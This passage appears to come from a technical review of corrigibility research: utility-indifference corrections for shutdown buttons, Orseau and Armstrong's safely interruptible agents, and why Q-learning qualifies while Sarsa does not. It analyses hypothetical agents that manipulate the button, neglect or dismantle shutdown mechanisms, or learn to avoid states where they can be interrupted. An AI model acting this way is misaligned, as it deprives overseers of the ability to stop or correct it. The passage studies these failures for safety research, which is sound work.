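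They therefore used a correction that depends on the first action:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing its work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f is already fixed when the agent chooses its final action, it can't affect that choice. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever is best under U_S, which is to shut down.

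Before a press, the two U_S terms cancel on average and leave E(U_N | no press, a). The worlds without a press have the same average, so the first action has this value whatever the chance of a press. An agent with this utility function won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely. It chooses its first action exactly as an agent with utility U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

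This can lead to poor planning even if the press gives the agent no new information. Suppose the agent can start a two-hour job worth 10 or a one-hour job worth 9, and an unfinished job is worth nothing. It knows that somebody is almost certain to press the button after an hour. It starts the two-hour job anyway, because that is the better choice if nobody presses the button, and it will probably finish nothing.

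### Managing the news

The correction also fails in the accident example. Suppose shutting down is worth 1 under U_S. Then f is 10 − 1 = 9 for the risky plan, so an accident followed by a shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10. The whole plan scores 10, although its average under U_N is 5.

In that example, a press is linked to bad news because of how the people at the button behave. Soares and colleagues show that the agent may also create such a link itself. Their agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means heads, so the plan scores 10 and the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would have a reason to remove it.

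The coin still lands tails half the time. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that can't reach its own button might manage the news in a more dangerous way, by committing itself to do something destructive after every disappointment so that people would press the button for it. If it expected people to shut it down after very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

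One attempted repair gives each goal a fixed weight in the calculation, whatever the actual chance of a button press. The entry on Armstrong's method in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, tests this with an asteroid that has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The agent gives normal operation a weight of 75 per cent and shutdown a weight of 25 per cent, and commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. A hit then has a weight of only 25 per cent in its calculations. The agent can use the same method to treat a lottery ticket as having a 75 per cent chance of winning.

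Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent should reason about what pressing the button would cause and ignore what it would be evidence for. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor worked out a version in which the agent cuts the links between the button and whatever leads to a press, so that a promise to press the button after an asteroid strike no longer seems to prevent the strike. The Arbital entry doesn't treat this as a solution, and raises the suspicion that such an agent might assign almost no probability to the actual world because it could no longer account for the real link between the button and other events.

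The argument was still going on in 2025, when Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*. The post quotes online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, including an account of MIRI's attempts to design a shutdown button. A reader answered that a known adjustment to Armstrong's method already deals with managing the news. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will get £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If somebody presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. A device then works out how long each journey would take from where he is and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

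This seems to solve the problem. If Bob runs into heavy traffic before the press, the device includes the traffic in both journey times, so a press can't make up for the delay. In the accident example, the correction would start from a world in which the accident had already happened, and the risky plan would score 5. Armstrong's grouping by history does the same thing. The device also avoids dividing zero by zero, because it calculates the journey to the bridge directly and doesn't need cases in which Bob was free to complete it. But a designer would need an equally good way to calculate what an AI would have achieved without the press.

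### Keeping the button working

Bob also has the odd habit, which the reader acknowledged, of not preparing for a change of destination. He could take a route to the bridge that is one minute slower but passes close to the cathedral, in case the button changed his destination. He won't accept even a one-second delay for this, because the device will make up for any loss.

Soares and colleagues prove the same thing about their agent and consider it the harder problem. In their example, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose U_N is 9.99 if the software stops the machines when somebody presses the button, and 10 if it lacks this feature. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. For the unsafe version, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the safe version, f is 9.99, so a press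 is worth 0 + 9.99 = 9.99. The agent therefore writes the unsafe software, and it would do so however low U_S was when the machines kept running.

The agent therefore violates the fourth requirement. It has no reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism or build one into its successors if doing so would interfere at all with its ordinary work. In this model, the failure follows from the fifth requirement, because an agent that behaved exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press would make the same choice. Designers have to decide how much ordinary work the agent should sacrifice for the button. Letting it sacrifice as much as necessary is also unsafe, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

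The two 2015 papers differ on whether Armstrong's own version has this flaw. *Corrigibility* says it avoids the problem, but that his agents would still take bad gambles as if they held false beliefs. Armstrong, however, wrote that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and might sacrifice anything it would value in the future for a tiny gain now. He thought a small change to the method might help with the maintenance problem, but he didn't supply one. His proof supports the more pessimistic reading, since it shows that before a change of goals the agent doesn't care how well it will do under the new goal. His 2017 post, *Learning values versus indifference*, makes the same point about learning, that an indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate or preserve the process by which it learns its values.

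### Agents that are still learning

All these methods assume that the agent can already estimate what it would gain with and without the change. *Corrigibility* considers a single press of the shutdown button. Armstrong's formula can handle a series of changes, each with its own compensating reward, but every change replaces one goal with another in a way planned in advance. The warehouse robot keeps the same goal however often people carry it in from the rain, and it needs a good estimate of what each job is worth.

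Suppose the reward for carrying a box is 1, but the robot currently estimates it at 0.2. If someone interrupts a trip and gives the robot the estimated reward of 0.2 instead, the interruption neither lowers nor corrects the estimate. The robot can learn the true reward only from uninterrupted trips. Whether it eventually does depends on how often people interrupt it, how often it keeps trying a job with a low estimated reward, and how it updates its estimates.

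## 2016: Interruption defined as overriding the agent's actions

In their 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong dropped the idea of compensating the agent for an interruption. The reward for each job stays as the designers set it, and nobody has to work out what the agent would have earned without the interruption. During an interruption, a rule written by the designers determines the agent's actions, and the agent receives whatever reward those actions earn.

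MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called this a new angle of attack on corrigibility, because it dealt with people changing an agent's everyday behaviour rather than its goals.

Orseau and Armstrong presented the paper in June 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and newspapers described it as Google's "big red button" for stopping a dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called that description misleading, because the technical challenge is to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the kill switch, not to install one.

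### The warehouse robot again

The numbers in the paper's warehouse example don't quite work. If each arrow in the paper's diagram takes one step, a trip outside takes two steps and earns a total of 1, or 0.5 per step, while sorting earns 0.6 per step. So the robot should stay indoors and sort even if it never rains, and the shutdowns don't change what it should do. Raising the reward for carrying a box to 1.6 fixes this.

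| Average reward per step | No shutdowns | Shutdown whenever it rains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort boxes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carry boxes, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carry boxes, reward 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the higher reward, carrying is the better job until people start shutting the robot down in the rain. (The slip has no effect on the theorems, since none of them uses the warehouse.)

If a person carries the robot in by hand whenever it rains, the robot comes to estimate that going out yields a reward of 0.8 per trip instead of 1.6. This estimate accurately reflects what happens to the robot, so a better learning algorithm would have no error to correct. Deleting the rainy trips from its records isn't a safe fix either, because deletion can introduce its own bias, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows.

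Now suppose the robot has another action outside, "return empty", which earns 0. When it rains, the operator sends a signal that makes the robot's controller execute "return empty", whatever the robot would otherwise have done. The robot records this as its own choice, with a reward of 0, which is what returning empty earns whether or not anybody interrupts it. It also records a reward of 1.6 every time it carries a box.

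The records must contain the action the robot executed. If they instead contained the action it would have chosen, the zero would count against carrying boxes, and the bias would return. Orseau and Armstrong say this idea solves half the problem. The other half is whether the learning algorithm draws the right conclusions from these records.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩:

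- **I**, the initiation function, takes everything that has happened so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when the robot detects that it is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a particular signal.
- **θ** is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each time step, that puts a cap on the chance of an interruption.
- **π^INT**, the interruption policy, chooses the actions during an interruption. It might move the robot away from the cliff or stop all motion.

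The chance of an interruption at step t, after history h, is θ_t × I(h). The agent makes a new random draw at every step. Its *base policy*, π, is what it follows the rest of the time. Putting these together gives an *interruptible policy*, INT^θ(π), which chooses action a with probability:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) × π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) × π(a | h)

Suppose the robot is outside, it is raining, and the operator has sent the signal, so I(h) = 1. The base policy always carries a box and the interruption policy always returns empty. If θ_t = 0.9, the robot returns empty with probability 0.9 and carries a box with probability 0.1. In dry weather the operator sends no signal, so I(h) = 0 and the robot always carries a box.

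I and θ together determine the chance that a press of the button takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a separate remark that θ_t = 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that somebody presses it. How often people press the button is a fact about the world, and a press reaches the agent as part of its history. I and θ are part of the agent's software, so the designers can set them. El Mhamdi and colleagues restate the scheme with a button that the agent observes as either pushed (I = 1) or released (I = 0), where θ_t is the probability that the agent obeys a pushed button at step t.

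The button sometimes does nothing because the agent has to explore. If θ were 1 from the start, the robot would never carry a box in the rain, and its estimate of that job's reward would never change from its initial value. With θ_t = 0.9, it gets to try the job on about one rainy trip in ten. Orseau and Armstrong require θ_t to rise towards 1, so the button can become as reliable as desired, but only eventually.

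This is a drawback because the button is least reliable early on, when the robot knows least and people most need to stop it. An operator can keep pressing, and each step gives the button another chance to work. With θ_t = 0.9, the chance that the robot ignores three presses in a row is only 1 in 1,000. But if the robot is at the edge of a cliff, it may fall after ignoring a single press.

Engineers who override an agent that has finished learning don't need the cap. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used the 2016 scheme for drones whose navigation software a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system may override. They assumed that every override works in deployment and set θ to 1. They also added a function, missing from the original scheme, that gives the probability that the supervisor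 hands back control after a given number of steps.

### Interventions that change the world

The scheme covers only interventions that replace the agent's own actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) makes this boundary explicit in a more general model. In that model, P_S(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s, and P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions change only P_A. If an intervention changes P_S instead, the learner cannot distinguish it from the task.

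*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learners, draws the same contrast between overriding an agent's action and forcing it to stay where it is. If a robot in a corridor tries to move forward and somebody holds it in place half the time, it learns that moving forward often fails there, which is a reason to take another route. If its controller instead replaces "move forward" with "wait", the robot learns that waiting gets it nowhere, while moving forward still works every time the robot does it.

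Carrying the warehouse robot in from the rain therefore changes its environment rather than overriding its actions. For the scheme to apply, the robot has to drive itself in. Cutting the power is also hard to fit into the scheme, because a machine without power follows no policy. Designers can treat a shutdown as a period in which the robot keeps choosing to stand still. If a shutdown instead ends the trial, the learner's rewards just stop early.

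Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, studied interruptions that do reduce the learner's reward in this way. Their simulated robot earns 10 points per step in one cell of a grid and loses 1 point per step anywhere else. Without interruptions, it earns 9,967 points in a 1,000-step trial. If a simulated person starts pressing a red button after training, and each press moves the robot away from that cell, the robot earns 5,655.

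A robot that is still learning could try an action that happens to block the button and find that doing so earns more reward. To prevent this, Riedl and Harrison propose connecting the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation when somebody presses the button. The robot keeps earning rewards there while a person steers the real machine to safety.

Overriding one agent can also change another agent's environment. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Adam sometimes takes over his self-driving car to brake, with Bob's car behind him on a narrow road. The override replaces an action of Adam's car and also slows the traffic ahead of Bob's car.

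Even for a single agent, an override changes where the agent ends up and the history it has to act on. Orseau and Armstrong list this as one of the two main problems that interruptions cause, along with the loss of exploration. Conrad and colleagues found a version of it in agents that had already finished training. Their drones used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. During an override, the network kept updating this memory with observations from manoeuvres it hadn't selected, and the risk of collision was higher after it regained control. In simulations, the best of three redesigned networks had 74 per cent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one. It received a signal showing that an override had replaced its last action.

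### Optimal with or without interruptions

Designers might want an agent to learn one of two policies. The *optimal policy* would collect the most reward if nobody ever interrupted the agent. The *int-optimal policy* is the base policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions that actually happen.

The optimal and int-optimal policies differ in the warehouse. With θ at 0.9, the robot brings back a box on every dry trip and on one rainy trip in ten, so a trip earns 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.88 on average, or 0.44 a step. Sorting earns 0.6 a step, so the int-optimal policy is to sort. The optimal policy is to carry boxes, because carrying earns 0.8 a step without interruptions.

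Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn the optimal policy and to act as if it will never be interrupted again. The int-optimal policy seems more sensible, since it makes the best of the robot's actual situation, but they reject it because an agent that takes interruptions into account has a reason to avoid them.

Sometimes this assumption is correct. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the paper gives the example of a Mars rover being trained on Earth. Whenever it goes out of bounds, the staff shut it down, put it back at the start and turn it on again. Nobody will do this on Mars, so a rover that had learned to rely on it would be badly prepared. The announcement also mentions an automated delivery vehicle that its owners don't fully trust and that shouldn't learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

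The assumption is wrong in the warehouse, where it will keep raining half the time. The robot will keep driving out into the rain and coming back empty, earning 0.44 a step when it could earn 0.6. The 2010 agent similarly did worse because it planned as if the explosives would fail. Whether the lost reward is acceptable depends on how often people interrupt the agent and how much harm it could do by avoiding interruption.

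### The definition of safe interruptibility

An agent that starts out knowing nothing can't follow the optimal policy immediately, so the definition concerns what happens in the long run. Here the base policy π includes the agent's learning, since it chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has seen so far. Let h_t be the history up to step t of an agent that people have been interrupting. Two values start from this history:

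- V*(h_t) is the expected discounted reward from following the optimal policy from then on.
- V_π(h_t) is the expected discounted reward from following the base policy from then on.

Both values are calculated as if there will be no further interruptions, even though the past contains some. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the two values.

Orseau and Armstrong's Definition 6 says that a base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is some sequence θ_t that tends to 1 and makes the shortfall vanish. It has to vanish with probability 1 in every environment in the class under consideration. The definition has a strong version and a weak one:

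- Strong: V*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞
- Weak: (1/t) × Σ [V*(h_k) − V_π(h_k)] → 0 as t → ∞, where the sum runs from k = 1 to t

The strong version requires the shortfall to become and stay as small as anyone likes, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time. Suppose the shortfall is 5 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The strong version fails because the shortfall keeps returning to 5. But by step 10,000 it has been 5 only four times, for an average of 0.002, and the average approaches zero as the steps continue. The weak version therefore holds, even though the agent never stops making large mistakes.

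The designers may choose a different θ for each combination of I and π^INT, but θ must always tend to 1. Otherwise, they could keep θ at 0 forever, and any agent that eventually learned its task would count as safely interruptible because interruptions would never take effect.

Both versions build on *asymptotic optimality*, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter proposed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Comparing the learner with an agent that had played perfectly from the start would be unfair in these environments, so the definition measures, at each step, how much better the optimal policy would do from the learner's current position.

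Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that gets itself trapped in an extremely bad state counts as optimal, because even the optimal policy can do no better from there. Safe interruptibility has the same problem. A robot that drives off a cliff because its button failed has no shortfall at the bottom if no policy could do better from there. The definition also allows any interruption policy, including one that steers the robot off the cliff, since it concerns what the agent learns from interruptions and not whether the interruptions themselves are safe.

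### Theorems 7 and 8

By Theorem 7, the optimal policy for a known environment is safely interruptible in the strong sense, for every I, θ and π^INT. In the one-line proof, the base policy is the optimal policy, so V*(h_t) and V_π(h_t) are equal after any history and the shortfall is zero at every step. Interruptions can change which situation the agent ends up in, but not what it would do there if it were not interrupted.

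Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 8 that the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense. Their counterexample is an environment with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a and b. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in s1.

- In s1, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in s1.
- In s1, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to s2.
- In s2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0.
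- The designers interrupt the agent only in s2, where they force it to take action b with probability θ.

If nobody interrupts the agent, it should always take action a. It then earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

With interruptions, an agent that tries to do this still earns 1 for its first step. In s2, it earns 1 with probability 1 − θ and 0 otherwise, and the discount halves this. Even if it then earned 1 at every later step, those steps would add only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Its value is therefore at most:

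1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ

This is 1.75 when θ is 0.5, and less when θ is higher. An agent that stays in s1 and keeps taking action b earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It never enters s2, so nobody interrupts it.

| Base policy | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions, θ at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take action a | 2 | At most 1.75 |
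| Stay in s1 with action b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Once θ reaches 0.5, the int-optimal policy is therefore to stay in s1. The definition compares the two policies without interruptions, which gives a shortfall of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The agent stays in s1 forever, so the average shortfall is also 0.2. Choosing a different sequence for θ doesn't help, because any sequence that tends to 1 eventually stays above 0.5.

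In this example the agent gives up a tenth of its reward at each step to avoid the only place where people can interrupt it. It doesn't disable anything or deceive anyone. It has no false beliefs about its environment, so teaching it more about the interruptions would only confirm its choice.

Theorem 7 suggests a simple way to build a safely interruptible agent. The designers let it learn without interruptions until it has found the optimal policy, and only then connect the button. This works if the agent can do all its learning somewhere safe and the task never changes afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong were interested in agents that keep learning while they work because their environment keeps changing. People have to be able to interrupt such an agent while its estimates are still forming, so those estimates will be based partly on experience from actions imposed by the interruption policy.

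## 2016: Why Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not

Q-learning and Sarsa each keep a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of state and action. The entry estimates the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards a *target*:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target

The learning rate, α, is a number from 0 to 1. If the old estimate is 2, the target is 1.5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95.

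The target is the reward r that the agent has just received plus a discounted estimate of what it can earn from its new state, s′. The two algorithms differ only in how they calculate that estimate:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′.
- Sarsa's target is r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

### Off-policy and on-policy learning

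In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) divide a learning algorithm into a learning policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and an update rule, which turns experience into new estimates. An *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning may base its updates on hypothetical actions. Q-learning's update target uses the best action in the next state s′ even if the agent then does something else, so it can learn the value of the optimal policy while the agent moves at random. Sarsa, an *on-policy* algorithm, uses only the actions the agent takes, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

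Some of those mistakes are deliberate, because a learner has to explore. An *ε-greedy* agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues point out that on-policy learning suits a robot exploring a dangerous place, because it accounts for the harm from exploratory mistakes. In one state of their example, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 if the agent never explores. But the first action leads to a state where a random move can lose reward. If half the agent's actions are exploratory, the first action is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, so the agent should switch to the second.

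An interruption affects Sarsa's target in the same way as an exploratory mistake. The target includes the estimated value of the agent's next action, even when that action is forced. Designers can let exploration fade as the agent learns, but safe interruptibility requires θ to rise towards 1.

### Both algorithms in the two-state example

In the two-state example from Theorem 8, with γ = 0.5, staying in s1 earns 0.9 per step and moving to s2 earns 1. An interruption in s2 forces action b, which earns 0, instead of action a, which earns 1. Sarsa's estimates also depend on where the agent goes from s2, so suppose both actions return it to s1.

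Both algorithms start with the correct estimates for an uninterrupted agent. In s1, these are 2 for moving on and 1.9 for staying; in s2, they are 2 for action a and 1 for action b. The agent moves on, receives its reward of 1, and then somebody forces it to take action b.

- Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate for moving on stays at 2.
- Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for moving on falls to 1.95.

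If the same thing happens on the next two trips, Sarsa's estimate for moving on falls to 1.905 and then to 1.864. The estimate for staying is still 1.9, so after three interruptions the agent ranks staying above moving on.

In the long run, each entry settles at the value where it equals its average target. For Q-learning, the highest estimate in either state is 2, which gives:

- Action a in s2: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
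- Action b in s2: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- Moving on from s1: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Staying in s1: 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9

None of these sums contains θ, so the values are the same however often people interrupt the agent.

For Sarsa, suppose that θ is close to 1 and that the agent ends up staying in s1. Its estimates are then:

- Staying in s1: 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8
- Action b in s2: 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9
- Moving on from s1: 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45

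Since 1.8 is more than 1.45, the agent does stay. (If action b left it in s2 instead of returning it to s1, moving on would be worth only 1.)

The same method gives Sarsa's estimates for other values of θ. When the agent stays in s1, action a in s2 is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9, and moving on is worth 1 + 0.5 × [θ × 0.9 + (1 − θ) × 1.9] = 1.95 − 0.5θ, which is less than 1.8 when θ is above 0.3.

| θ | Q-learning: move on | Q-learning: stay | Sarsa: move on | Sarsa: stay |
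| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Close to 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.80 |

Of the two algorithms, only Sarsa estimates the agent's actual return accurately. If people force action b on nearly every visit to s2, an agent that keeps moving on receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted return of 1.33. Q-learning's estimate is 2 because it assumes that nobody will interrupt the agent again.

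Sarsa also ranks the two actions in s2 correctly, with 1.9 for a and 0.9 for b. The interruptions lower only the value of arriving in s2. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this holds for Sarsa in general. Its value estimates reflect changes to its future actions but not to its current one.

### Theorem 14: Q-learning

Theorem 14 says that Q-learning's base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense, provided that θ tends to 1 and these conditions hold:

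1. The environment is a finite MDP, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
2. Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
3. For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
4. The base policy becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually stops exploring and picks the action with the highest estimate.
5. The interruptible policy takes every action in every state infinitely often.

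The first condition excludes a cliff that the robot can fall off but not climb back up. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that I and the interruption policy depend only on the current state, mainly to simplify the proofs.

A learning rate of 1/n at an entry's nth update meets the third condition and makes the estimate a plain average of all its targets so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the estimate can recover from any bad start. The squares of these terms add up to about 1.64, so random variation in the rewards can average out. With a constant learning rate, the estimate would keep jumping with every unusually high or low reward.

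For learners that nobody interrupts, Singh and colleagues apply the last two conditions to a single policy and call them "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Orseau and Armstrong's version, int-GLIE, requires the base policy to become greedy, because safe interruptibility is about what the agent would do if left alone. It also requires the interruptible policy to keep exploring, because that policy produces the agent's experience.

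The proof first shows that the estimates converge to the optimal values. Suppose that no entry in the table is wrong by more than 1. The highest estimate in the next state is then wrong by at most 1, and with γ = 0.5 the average target is wrong by at most 0.5. With enough updates, every entry gets as close as required to this smaller limit. The same reasoning then reduces the limit to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on towards zero. An entry improves only if the agent continues to update it, so the agent must take every action infinitely often. (Orseau and Armstrong's printed formula for the average target omits γ, but their update rule includes it and the argument needs it.)

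This part of the argument is a standard result about Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong cite rather than prove. It holds whether the base policy or the interruption policy selected an action, because the average reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the action. In the second part, the base policy becomes greedy and its estimates become correct, so its choices become optimal and the shortfall disappears.

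### How quickly θ can rise

The fifth condition is the hard one to meet. Imagine a state in which people press the button on every visit. The agent gives some action a low estimate, and the interruption policy never takes it. To try this action, the agent has to ignore the button, decide to explore, and then happen to pick that action out of the m available. The probability of all this on a given visit is:

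(1 − θ) × ε × 1/m

If these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits, the agent tries the action infinitely often with probability 1. If their sum is finite, the agent eventually stops trying the action. This follows from the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma. The ordinary lemma requires independent events, but here each action changes the estimates that later choices depend on.

Proposition 11 gives two schedules that meet the condition. In the first, n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

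ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The product of ε and 1 − θ is cc′/n, and its sum over n is infinite. The calculation assumes that people press the button on every visit, so the same schedule works for every initiation function and every interruption policy.

The next table compares this schedule (first row) with four others. All constants are 1, and n starts at 3 for schedules with a logarithm.

| ε | 1 − θ | Product | Sum over all visits | θ at visit 10,000 |
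| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | Infinite | 0.99 |
| 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n^1.5 | About 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 1/n | 1/ln n | 1/(n ln n) | Infinite | 0.89 |
| 1/ln n | (ln n)/n | 1/n | Infinite | 0.999 |
| At most 1 | 1/n² | At most 1/n² | At most 1.64 | 0.99999999 |

Singh and colleagues proved that exploration at a rate proportional to 1/n is enough for an agent that nobody interrupts. In the second row, the same rate is too low because the agent can explore only when it isn't interrupted. The fourth row has a more reliable button than the first, but the agent has to explore more. In the last row, θ rises so quickly that no amount of exploration would be enough.

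The guarantee is weak in practice. With two actions and both constants at 1, the first schedule ensures an average of about 5 tries of the neglected action in the first 10,000 visits, and about 7 in the first million. Designers can set c′ to 0.01 to make the button work 99 per cent of the time from the first visit, but this divides the guaranteed number of tries by 100.

Proposition 11's second schedule depends on the total number of steps, t:

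ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t

This θ rises much more slowly. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, it reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.99 after about 10^43. The slow rise is needed because the agent may have to make several exploratory moves in a row, without interruption, to reach a particular state. Each of those moves multiplies the probability by ε × (1 − θ). If that product were 1/t, even two moves in a row would have a probability of 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² over all steps is finite. Any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t, so with logarithms the sum is infinite however many moves the agent needs.

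El Mhamdi and colleagues, who extended both schedules to several agents, also call the convergence really slow. They attribute this to designing for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and suggest that a faster rate may be enough in practical applications. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### Theorem 15: Sarsa

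Sarsa fails even when it explores enough. Theorem 15 says that it is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

Without interruptions, Sarsa does learn the optimal policy if it meets the GLIE conditions. Singh and colleagues proved this by writing its target as Q-learning's target plus an extra term:

γ × [Q(s′, a′) − the highest Q in s′]

The extra term is zero when the agent takes the best action next, and negative when it takes a worse one. As exploration fades, the term's average tends to zero, so Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

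Interruptions prevent the extra term from disappearing. In s2, as θ approaches 1, the term tends to 0.5 × (0.9 − 1.9) = −0.5. Sarsa therefore learns a value of 1.45 for moving on, 0.5 less than the 1.95 it would be worth if the agent could choose freely in s2.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof begins by showing that Sarsa's estimates still converge. The argument about shrinking errors works again, because the target now averages the estimate for a forced action and the estimate for the best action. If neither is wrong by more than 1, their average isn't either, and the discount then reduces the error. The estimates therefore settle where each Q(s, a) equals r plus γ times the average, over possible next states s′, of:

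θI(s′) × [average Q of the forced action] + (1 − θI(s′)) × [highest Q in s′]

These are the correct values for an agent that people continue to interrupt. An agent that acts greedily on them follows the int-optimal policy, so the counterexample from Theorem 8 applies and the agent falls short by 0.2 in s1. Exploration sometimes takes the agent to s2, where the shortfall is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. The average shortfall therefore never approaches zero.

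### Theorem 17: Safe Sarsa

The repair changes only the action that Sarsa uses in its target. When an interruption forces the agent's next action, the agent still carries it out, but *Safe Sarsa* draws another action from the base policy and uses that action's estimate in the target. In s2, the base policy nearly always picks action a, so the target for moving on is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as in Q-learning.

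By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense under the same conditions as Q-learning. Its average target no longer contains θ and is the same as Sarsa's without interruptions. Its estimates therefore converge to the values that Sarsa would have learned without interruptions. Since the base policy becomes greedy, these are the optimal values.

Safe Sarsa still counts the cost of its own exploratory mistakes. If ε stays at 0.2 in the two-state example, its estimates settle at 1.93 for moving on and 1.86 for staying, slightly below the 2 and 1.9 of Q-learning. They are the same for every θ below 1. (The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an agent with a fixed ε never becomes greedy.)

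### What off-policy learning contributes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* explains the result by saying that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are indifferent to the policy that generates their behaviour. This is correct about the update rule, but the proof also requires the agent to explore enough and record the correct action. If either condition fails, an interrupted Q-learning agent can end up with exactly the same estimates as Sarsa.

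| Algorithm, with θ at or close to 1 | Move on | Stay | What the agent learns to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, with all conditions met | 2 | 1.9 | Move on |
| Q-learning, with θ = 1 from the start | 1.45 | 1.8 | Stay |
| Q-learning, recording the action it chose | 1.45 | 1.8 | Stay |
| Sarsa | 1.45 | 1.8 | Stay |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | Move on |

In the second row, the estimate for action a in s2 stays at its starting value of 0 because the agent never takes that action. The highest estimate in s2 is therefore 0.9, for action b, so moving on is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Q-learning can use an action in its target without the agent taking it next, but it learns that action's value only when the agent does take it.

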